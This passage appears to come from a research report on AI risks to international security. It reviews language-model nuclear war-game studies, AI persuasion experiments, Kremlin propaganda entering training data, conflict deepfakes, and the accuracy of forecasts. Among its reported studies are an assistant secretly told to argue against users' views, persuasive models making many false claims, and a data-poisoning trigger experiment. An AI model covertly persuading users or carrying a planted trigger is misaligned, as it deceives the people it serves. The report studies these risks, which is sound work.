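AI could also make nuclear powers less confident that their weapons would survive a first strike. If a state thinks a rival can use AI to track its mobile launchers or submarines, it may disperse them or prepare to fire sooner, even if the tracking doesn't work. Conventional weapons can add to this fear. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Ukraine's security service said some drones had switched to AI guidance after losing their signal.

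The Federation of American Scientists recommends independent review, audit logs and tests of how people use the software for systems close to nuclear decisions.

### Experiments with simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had one language model at a time play eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 kinds of action, from trade talks to nuclear attack. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave models and security experts the same US–China crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had models lead two rival nuclear powers against each other. Jensen and colleagues asked models standalone multiple-choice questions about real countries.

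| Study | Players | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Five models | 10 runs in each of three scenarios per model | All models escalated at first; nuclear attacks were rare except from a model without safety training |
| Lamparth and colleagues | 214 experts in 48 teams; three GPT models | 80 simulated games per set-up | Models chose 9 to 16 of 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did |
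| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games, 329 turns | Tactical nuclear weapons used in 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight models | 151 scenarios, about 380,000 answers | Nuclear threat or use chosen in 8% to 23% of answers on escalation |

Rivera and colleagues' results are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are old. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while a version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in about 7% of its actions, which suggests that such training can make a large difference. Some of the simulated countries also had instructions to challenge the existing order, which made conflict more likely from the start.

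Lamparth and colleagues' study is the only one of the four that included human players. Teams advised the US president after Chinese militia boats confronted American warships near Taiwan, and again after a US AI weapon misfired and killed some of the Chinese crew. Payne describes the models in this study as "significantly more aggressive" than the humans, but the results were more mixed. All three models were more likely than the human experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, though two were also more likely to recommend using the AI weapon to select targets.

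The models did not simulate individual people well. Telling them that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their choices, and the discussions they simulated were unrealistically harmonious. This is a serious flaw in a crisis simulation, because a cautious leader and a reckless one could respond to the same accident in opposite ways.

The game's rules help to explain Payne's 95%, the most alarming figure. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. No model ever made a concession, which would usually have cost it territory. The game also raised some actions to a higher level at random to represent accidents. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and in two of those cases a model had chosen a less extreme action that an accident then raised to all-out war.

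Counting whole games rather than single decisions also makes nuclear use look more common. In Jensen and colleagues' study, the model most willing to use nuclear weapons chose them in 1.9% of its answers on escalation. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions (329 turns, two players, 21 games). If a model had a 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons at each independent decision, it would use them at least once in 1 − 0.981^31, or about 45%, of games. This explains a good part of the difference between the studies, and the incentives to escalate in Payne's games could explain much of the rest.

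More worryingly, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Its win rate rose from zero to 75%. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so time pressure may not fully explain the change. But real crises often have deadlines, and officials who tested the model only in open-ended games would have thought it unusually cautious.

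Models' answers can also vary when a question is repeated or a test changes slightly. In Jensen and colleagues' study, models gave the same answer to all five repetitions of an escalation question only 43% of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, whereas *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier study in which models were most aggressive when playing the United States. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models in a game where only one side had nuclear weapons, and Jensen and colleagues report that some recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese.

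The usual objection to these experiments is that simulated players bear no consequences. A model does not lose a city or an election, and Payne suggests that it may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. This is a good reason not to treat its choices as predictions of what human leaders would do, but a weaker reason to ignore them as evidence of what a model would advise, because a model advising a real president would bear no consequences either.

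There is little evidence on how leaders would respond to such advice. None of the four experiments gave a model's recommendations to experienced officials and measured whether the officials changed their minds. Models released since the experiments might also behave differently. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no method yet exists for verifying that an advanced model will not cause catastrophic escalation.

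### Chips, copied models and Taiwan

Governments' expectations of AI could also cause a crisis. Al-Monitor quotes a speaker at a Palantir event who argued that a system that cuts the time to strike from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. A Chinese official who believes this has reason to fear American AI even if Maven is less impressive than its supporters say. Garcia argues that military secrecy makes this worse because neither side can check what the other has.

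The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, and China began restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, in 2023. The US controls slow China's progress, but they don't force it to choose between war and collapse within months, because the chips it already owns will keep working for years. This makes them different from the US oil embargo on Japan in 1941, to which people who fear escalation sometimes compare them. Japan was using up its oil reserves under the embargo, and it attacked Pearl Harbor a few months after the embargo began.

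American companies and officials have also accused Chinese laboratories of copying US models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of this in January 2025. Copying could shorten a US lead and make it less frightening to Beijing, but it also gives Washington a reason to tighten its controls. On its own, such a dispute seems much more likely to lead to sanctions than to war.

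Taiwan is more dangerous because it makes most of the world's most advanced chips and China claims the island as its territory. A blockade could cut off the supply of new AI chips to much of the world, including the United States. That risk might make Washington more willing to defend Taiwan, or make Beijing more cautious, because China's economy also depends on the island's factories. But China's claim is decades older than modern AI, so a war over Taiwan would pass the counterfactual test only if chips affected when China attacked, whether the United States joined in or how far the fighting spread.

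AI could lead to war most directly by making a government fear that a rival would gain a decisive and permanent lead. Attacking the rival's data centres or chip factories would make sense to that government only if p × q × L is greater than C, where p is the chance that the rival would otherwise gain such a lead, q is the chance that an attack would prevent it, L is the loss from falling behind and C is the loss from attacking, including retaliation. If p is 30% and q is 50%, L would have to be nearly seven times as large as C.

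Between nuclear powers, the harm from an open attack, C, could include the destruction of both countries, so few expected losses would be large enough to justify one. C would be lower for sabotage, especially if the attacker expected to remain hidden, but a government could misjudge how the victim would respond. Payne's models often generated arguments for acting before an opportunity closed, but the instructions in some scenarios included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Whether real leaders would think the same way depends largely on how sure they are that the other side is about to win.

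## Experiments and field studies on AI-made propaganda and false evidence

Leaders rely on the information that reaches them to judge whether a rival is about to win or attack. AI could distort that information slowly, by shifting public opinion over months or years, or quickly, with a fake video or satellite image during a crisis. Researchers have tested the slow kind of influence on tens of thousands of people. Crisis fakes probably matter more for a forecast that ends in 2030, but the evidence on them is mostly a handful of cases.

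### How propaganda or a fake could lead to a crisis

For slow influence to cause a crisis, propaganda has to reach people, change their minds and keep them changed until they vote or protest. Enough people have to be persuaded to change their government's policy, and that policy then has to lead to a confrontation. Opponents can argue back at every stage, and most of the effect could disappear along the way.

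A fake released during a crisis only has to fool a leader or a crowd briefly, if it reaches them before anyone can check it and they respond with something that is hard to undo. For example, if a mob burns down an embassy over a fake video of a massacre, a correction an hour later comes too late.

Fakes can also do harm by giving people a reason to reject real evidence. Suppose a drone films soldiers killing prisoners, and their government says AI made the video. Its allies can't quickly prove otherwise, so they put off sanctions, and the killing continues. The denial works because people know convincing fakes exist, even though the government made none. Law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of such denials the "liar's dividend".

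In a 2024 study of more than 15,000 Americans, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians can regain support by dismissing a scandal as misinformation. Doing so won back some support when the scandal was reported in writing, but not when it was shown on video. The experiments took place before AI could make convincing video cheaply, so dismissing a video may work better now.

In Gabon, such doubts came shortly before an attempted coup. President Ali Bongo had been out of public view for months after a stroke when he gave a speech on video at the end of 2018. Some opponents called the video a deepfake (an AI-made imitation of a real person), though later analysis found no sign of manipulation. Soldiers tried to seize power a week later. They cited the speech as evidence that Bongo was unfit to rule, so his illness probably mattered more than the rumour.

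### What a conversation with AI can change

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of persuasion experiments, with 76,977 responses from adults in the UK. Each person discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes similar experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses.

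All of these people had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose assistant to use as they liked. For one group, the assistant covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used a normal assistant for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

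| Experiment | Contact with AI | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| UK political issues | One chat of about nine minutes | 9.4 points on a 100-point scale |
| US election, 2024 | One chat about a candidate | 3.9 points towards Harris among likely Trump voters; 1.5 towards Trump among likely Harris voters |
| Canadian and Polish elections, 2025 | One chat about a candidate | About 10 points among opposing voters |
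| UK petitions | One chat of about seven minutes | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more people signed, in two studies |
| Basic income, hidden persuasion | Eight weeks of ordinary use | About 1 percentage point in a hypothetical vote |
| Basic income, open persuasion | One chat | 21 percentage points in a hypothetical vote |

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people a month after a single chat with GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the original shift in their views remained. Talking to GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. For GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, the difference was 52%.

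Models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. In the most persuasive set-ups, a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. The average was about six claims, with 16% inaccurate. The most persuasive set-ups therefore produced six or seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one on average. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. A propagandist could therefore persuade people with claims that are mostly true but one-sided, and fact-checkers would have little to correct.

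Propagandists also don't need a frontier model. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which replies would persuade people, then used it to choose among the answers of a small, freely available model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o. Tailoring arguments with personal data added less than half a point on average.

Whether AI adds anything to ordinary propaganda depends on how it compares with human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive, and it can hold thousands of conversations at once.

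Telling people that AI wrote a message may not make them less likely to be persuaded by it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved views by nearly 10 points out of 100, and adding a label made no significant difference. A reputation for bias seems to reduce persuasion more than a label does. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a chatbot is less persuasive when people think it takes political sides.

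### Why the effects shrink outside the laboratory

In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, an AI assistant's hidden persuasion moved attitudes toward basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from a single open conversation. The researchers chose basic income because it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money, but the assistant mentioned it in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never saw a mention.

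Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. After adjusting for it, the researchers estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on people who saw such arguments because of the hidden instructions. That is twice the overall figure but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The other reason is that a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

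Longer or more frequent arguments would probably be more persuasive, but people would be more likely to notice them. Even with these brief mentions, people rated the assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

In an election, the effect depends on how many people a campaign reaches. If 2% of voters have a conversation that moves them 10 points, and 40% of the shift lasts until they vote, average opinion moves by 0.02 × 10 × 0.4, or 0.08 points. Few people seek out such conversations. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 touched on elections or voting, and about 0.01% included requests for advice on how to vote. A rival campaign can use the same tools, which would cancel some of the remaining effect.

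This is good evidence that a hidden instruction would not swing a country's opinion within weeks, but it doesn't rule out that a determined effort over years could. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions and did not train the model to persuade. A government that controlled a popular chatbot could change its instructions, train it to persuade, and slant its answers on many subjects.

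Average opinion is also a poor guide to the risk of unrest, because a riot needs only a small number of angry people. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI changed attitudes mainly among people who disagreed with a petition, but increased signing mainly among those who already supported it. If the same is true of street protests, AI could increase turnout without changing many minds. But signing a petition is a much smaller step than joining a riot, and no experiment has tested whether AI can get people to take such risks.

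### Elections in 2024 and 2026

Many experts expected AI fakes to disrupt elections in 2024, when about half the world's population lived in countries that held national votes. In a survey the World Economic Forum published that January, specialists ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them to stay home.

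The election disruption experts had feared did not occur. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain found 16 AI fakes that went viral during the British general election and 11 during the European and French elections, with no sign that they changed any result. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 cases of AI use in elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them. In the deceptive cases, people could have made similar content cheaply without AI.

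These findings are evidence against the forecast of obvious, large-scale disruption, but they don't prove that AI had no effect. A shift of half a percentage point would be very hard to detect in an election result, and researchers see little of what people share in private messages.

The most serious case that year was in Romania. In December 2024 the constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, the surprise leader. The documents pointed to networks of accounts and paid influencers. Online influence can lead a state to take a decision this drastic, but no public evidence shows that this campaign needed AI.

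AI content was far more common in the US midterms of November 2026. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-made ads, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). That is over 3,000 times the total for the 2024 cycle, which implies that campaigns spent at most about $62,000 then. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

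The real total may be higher, because researchers can miss AI that leaves no obvious trace. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that its team looks for news reports, disclaimers and visual signs of AI, and that its count is too low. Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclosure. The true share without a disclosure could be larger, because searching for disclaimers makes disclosed ads easier to find.

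Spending shows how willing campaigns are to use AI, not whether it won them votes. An AI-made ad may contain a deepfake of an opponent or just a generated picture of a factory in place of a stock photo. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites growing evidence that such ads can backfire because Americans distrust AI. These were also American campaigns competing with one another, a very different setting from an international crisis.

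### Propaganda in AI training data

Propagandists can also try to influence the chatbots that people already use. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has published millions of pieces of Russian propaganda. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), argues that the network almost certainly aims to shape AI models' answers. The lab's researchers looked for the network's articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models.

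The archive contained 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A single monthly release has roughly 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one release, they would make up only 0.002% of it.

DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from them, because it used a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 whose training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its material. Given the opening of an older article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. But it reproduced nothing from another Russian propaganda site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. So being in the archive is not enough for a model to reproduce a page, perhaps because developers filter out low-quality pages. Even a model that can complete an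 article may not present its claims as true when asked about them.

DFRLab nevertheless expects the Pravda material to skew models' answers, and cites a 2025 experiment in which as few as 250 malicious documents compromised a model. In that experiment, models learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Changing what a model says about the war in Ukraine is harder, because the training data also includes a lot of accurate reporting about the war.

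Many chatbots also search the web as they answer, and tests disagree widely on how often they repeat Russian claims. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found in March 2025 that chatbots repeated Pravda's claims 33% of the time. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) describes a later study of four chatbots in which only 5% of answers repeated disinformation. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, also found much lower rates than earlier audits, which they criticise for relying on a few questions. When chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

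In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers. GDI deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage, where a chatbot that searches the web may find only propaganda. The 70% figure therefore doesn't apply to ordinary questions about Ukraine, for which chatbots can find plenty of reliable reporting.

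The same conditions could arise in the first hour of a crisis. If people ask a chatbot about an explosion near a border before journalists have arrived, the only pages about it may come from one side's propagandists. The problem could be constant in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

### Fakes in recent conflicts

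India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, fought for four days in May 2025. During the fighting, a video appeared to show Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Chatterjee (2025) explains in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake* that the voice was AI-made and did not match the lips. Several news outlets had already published the story and later deleted it, according to Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site.

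There is no public evidence that the video changed a decision by either government. Pakistan knew how many jets it had lost, and India had its own radar and pilots' reports. The two countries agreed a ceasefire on 10 May, a day after Chatterjee's article appeared. The video could more easily have affected the Indian and Pakistani publics, who had no such sources, and made it harder for leaders to stop fighting.

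A later fake was potentially more dangerous because it concerned the ceasefire. It showed Donald Trump saying that India had broken the truce with a drone attack on Pakistani civilians. Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* (2025) found that the video, which had more than 344,000 views on Facebook, was an altered clip from 2020. The ceasefire held. Pakistan's government could check whether an attack had taken place and ask Washington what Trump had said.

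Much of the false information in that conflict didn't need AI. Global Voices (2025) describes invented reports of strikes on Indian military posts and an account that urged people to spread any news that damaged Pakistan, "true or false". AI fakes continued after the fighting stopped. BOOM's *A Nuclear Rivalry Enters The Deepfake Era* describes a coordinated campaign against India, including a fake video of India's air chief that appeared within hours of a fatal jet crash in Dubai.

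The 2026 war with Iran brought more fake satellite images. The *Tehran Times* picture of a wrecked US radar site in Qatar was an altered view of a base in Bahrain. Digital Journal reports that a row of cars parked in identical positions before and after the supposed attack showed that the picture was fake. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* reports that a hidden Google watermark confirmed that AI had made at least part of it. US commanders could check the state of their own bases, and there is no sign that the picture affected any government's decisions.

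Fakes about economic targets may be more likely to work, because traders can't inspect the sites. DW found an image of Qatar's Ras Laffan refinery with the same plume of smoke copied several times. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon caused a brief dip in US share prices. A longer fall in energy or bank shares could pressure governments, but markets have so far recovered quickly once officials denied a story.

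In July 2026 Google added a tool to Google Earth that made fake satellite images from typed requests. NPR used it to make images of fires on and near Iran's Kharg Island and of a flooded US Capitol. Henk van Ess, an open-source researcher, asked it for images of a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza, and told NPR that the tool refused nothing. Google removed it a day after the launch. No other decision is known to have changed because of the tool.

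As safeguards, the tool's fakes carried watermarks and were kept separate from real Google Earth imagery, Fortune (2026) reports. But analysts use Google Earth to check whether other pictures are real, and the Federation of American Scientists complained in *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* that Google was degrading its own product. If people stop trusting the reference images, a government accused of an atrocity will find it easier to dismiss genuine satellite evidence.

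### Main cause or aggravating factor

The best argument that false information could be a main cause of a major security event comes from the Gulf crisis of 2017. That May, hackers broke into Qatar's state news agency and published invented remarks by the country's ruler that praised Iran. Less than two weeks later, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut ties with Qatar and closed transport routes, a boycott that lasted three and a half years. The hackers used text, but today they could add a fake video of the ruler saying the words.

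But those governments had quarrelled with Qatar for years, and some had withdrawn their ambassadors in 2014. US intelligence officials reportedly concluded that the Emirates had arranged the hack, which the Emirates denied. If the officials were right, at least one of the governments knew the remarks were false and used them as an excuse. Governments that want a confrontation can usually find another excuse, and in that case AI would fail the counterfactual test.

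Leaders can also be fooled. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister responded to an invented story about an Israeli nuclear threat by reminding Israel on Twitter that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel said the story was false, and the exchange ended there. The two countries were not in a crisis, so there was time to correct the mistake.

False information is more likely to aggravate a major crisis than to cause one. Governments usually have radar, satellites and diplomats to check a claim before they use force, and none of the recent wartime fakes is known to have changed a government's decision. Propaganda that works through public opinion is also slow, and only about four years remain before the end of 2030. The US practitioners who ranked disinformation among their top threats could still be right, because it can do a lot of harm without starting a war.

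AI can play a significant role in a conflict it did not start by making it worse. Suppose two countries' troops clash at a border, and an AI-made fake video of executed prisoners brings huge crowds onto the streets of one capital. The leader might have accepted a ceasefire that evening but now orders another week of strikes. Investigators would find it hard to prove that the video made the conflict larger, because the leader could say the strikes were always planned.

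## How earlier forecasts about AI and security turned out

The forecast that AI fakes would disrupt the 2024 elections was wrong. That alone is weak evidence about 2030, but enough other forecasts have known outcomes to give some idea of how far to trust experts. Political experts and officials have been overconfident, and forecasters of every kind have underestimated how quickly AI would pass difficult tests. Much less is known about the accuracy of forecasts of AI-related harm, because most of their deadlines have not passed.

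### Political and security judgement

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of political forecasting from the mid-1980s to 2003. He collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Their forecasts were only slightly better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, cites this result as a reason to ask whether they can foresee progress in their own field.

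Tetlock later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament in which more than 2,000 volunteers made nearly a million forecasts about international politics. The most accurate 2% of volunteers became known as superforecasters. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), their combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.146 (lower is better), a quarter lower than the 0.195 of regular forecasters. However, tournament questions have precise wording and a known deadline, unlike most real decisions.

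Jeffrey Friedman has since tested security officials themselves in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). He analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries, who were studying at four defence colleges and schools in Canada, Europe and the United States. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

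When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so they would have done better by answering 50% to everything, which always scores 0.25.

The statements that the officials considered more likely were true more often, but overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. If someone says 90% about many statements and 57% of them are true, the average score is 0.57 × 0.1² + 0.43 × 0.9², or about 0.35. The same person would get a better score, just under 0.25, by saying 57% each time.

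Friedman also had a randomly chosen group spend two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier officials had been. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better), and almost all of the improvement came from giving more cautious answers. That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, but the group still did worse than someone who always says 50%.

Officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were shown. Friedman asked half of one group how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked the other half the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%, so the wording could add about five percentage points to an answer. That hardly matters for an estimate of 50%, but it would be much larger than a true probability of 1%. Surveys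 about AI usually ask whether a disaster will happen rather than whether it won't.

These were quick answers, mostly about present facts. The officials were even more overconfident about future events, though those questions may have been harder. People who forecast for a living can do better. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident, and another of 199 US intelligence judgements about nuclear proliferation, which were overconfident at first but improved.

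Friedman's results are a poor basis for correcting practitioners' estimates of an AI catastrophe. Statements that officials gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, but many of the statements on Friedman's questionnaires were true, whereas disasters that kill ten million people are extremely rare. Someone who gives such a disaster a 10% chance could easily be too high, even if their 10% estimates are usually too low on everyday questions.

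### Forecasts of what AI would be able to do

Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, commissioned forecasts of AI's scores on several tests. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the forecast for mid-2022 was about 13%, but the best model scored about 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Steinhardt's predictions and those on Metaculus were the best calibrated, while those of superforecasters at the company Hypermind were furthest off. A year later, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

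The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 allows a fuller comparison. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, covers the 38 of its 172 questions that have known answers. These are the average probabilities that each group gave to what AI went on to achieve:

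| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same advances in language models improved all four scores, so it is more reasonable to treat the results as one large surprise than as four separate errors. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'.

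The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much in 2024 as the machines actually did, and they thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would be much cheaper than it was. The experts' advantage on AI did not extend to the other subjects, and across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

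In both groups, individual forecasters did no better than a rule of predicting no change or a rule of predicting that trends would continue. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on such questions. Predicting no change would also have been accurate about AI catastrophes so far, and would remain accurate until the first one occurred.

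In 2025, Murphy and colleagues asked LEAP's forecasters about a much harder test of AI, which was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Only one of these seven famous mathematics problems had been solved. The median expert forecast was 60% by 2040, with a quarter of the experts below 30% and another quarter above 81%. On a Metaculus question by the user isinlor (2020), 61 forecasters expected the next solution, with or without AI, in September 2031.

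Little more than a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns equations that engineers and weather forecasters use to describe fluids (Fortune, 2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs, certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

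The forecasts for earlier dates are harder to judge. For the end of 2030, the median was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the answer depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after a solution is published before awarding the prize. If a journal publishes one of the proofs in 2027, the institute could recognise it in 2029 at the earliest. The wait was seven years for the only problem solved before.

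So the official answer for 2030 could still be no. Mayland gave 40% for that date. If the institute recognises a proof in time, Mayland's Brier score will be 0.36 and the median expert's will be 0.63. If it doesn't, Mayland will score 0.16 and the median expert 0.04, so the experts who expected less from AI will get the better score even though AI had already succeeded. Some may sensibly have given low figures because of the waiting period, but that can't explain much of the doubt about 2040.

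### Biological risk, where a milestone came early and the effect didn't

Forecasts about AI and biology are the best test of whether an advance in AI makes a disaster more likely, because researchers asked about both the advance and the disaster. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 leading forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

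Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that a disaster by 2030 is about five times as likely as they thought. Over four years, a yearly risk of 0.3% comes to about 1.2%, and a yearly risk of 1.5% to about 5.9%.

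There is a good reason not to take these conditional forecasts literally. Someone who expects a milestone in the 2030s will imagine it arriving in a world where AI has improved in many other ways and more people know how to misuse it. When it arrives years early, much of what made it seem dangerous may not have happened yet.

A later survey supports this reading. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, taken before the results of a laboratory trial were known. The survey began after August 2025, when AI had already passed the virology milestone, yet the median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison isn't direct, because the participants were different and the definition was slightly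 wider, also counting outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, but a fivefold jump in the estimate should still have been visible.

The trial's results surprised the forecasters in the other direction. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use language models.

| Success rate on all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
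|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Each group had roughly 76 people, of whom about five succeeded without AI and four with it. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI, but they do rule out anything close to the expected 27%, or about 20 people. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, even for novices without AI, perhaps because tasks they do every day no longer seem difficult to them.

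After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This was a reasonable response to one trial of models from the summer of 2025, which are now well behind the best models. The forecasters expected the AI group's success rate to reach only 11% if someone repeats the trial in 2030. Given their record on AI progress, that could easily be too low.

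The experts' estimates also depended heavily on what governments and companies do. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to carry out a dangerous procedure, but at 0.4% if AI models were also protected against misuse and suppliers of key materials were required to run checks. If such safeguards are in place in 2030, the absence of an event won't show that the forecasters exaggerated the danger.

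### Three forecasts about AI in security

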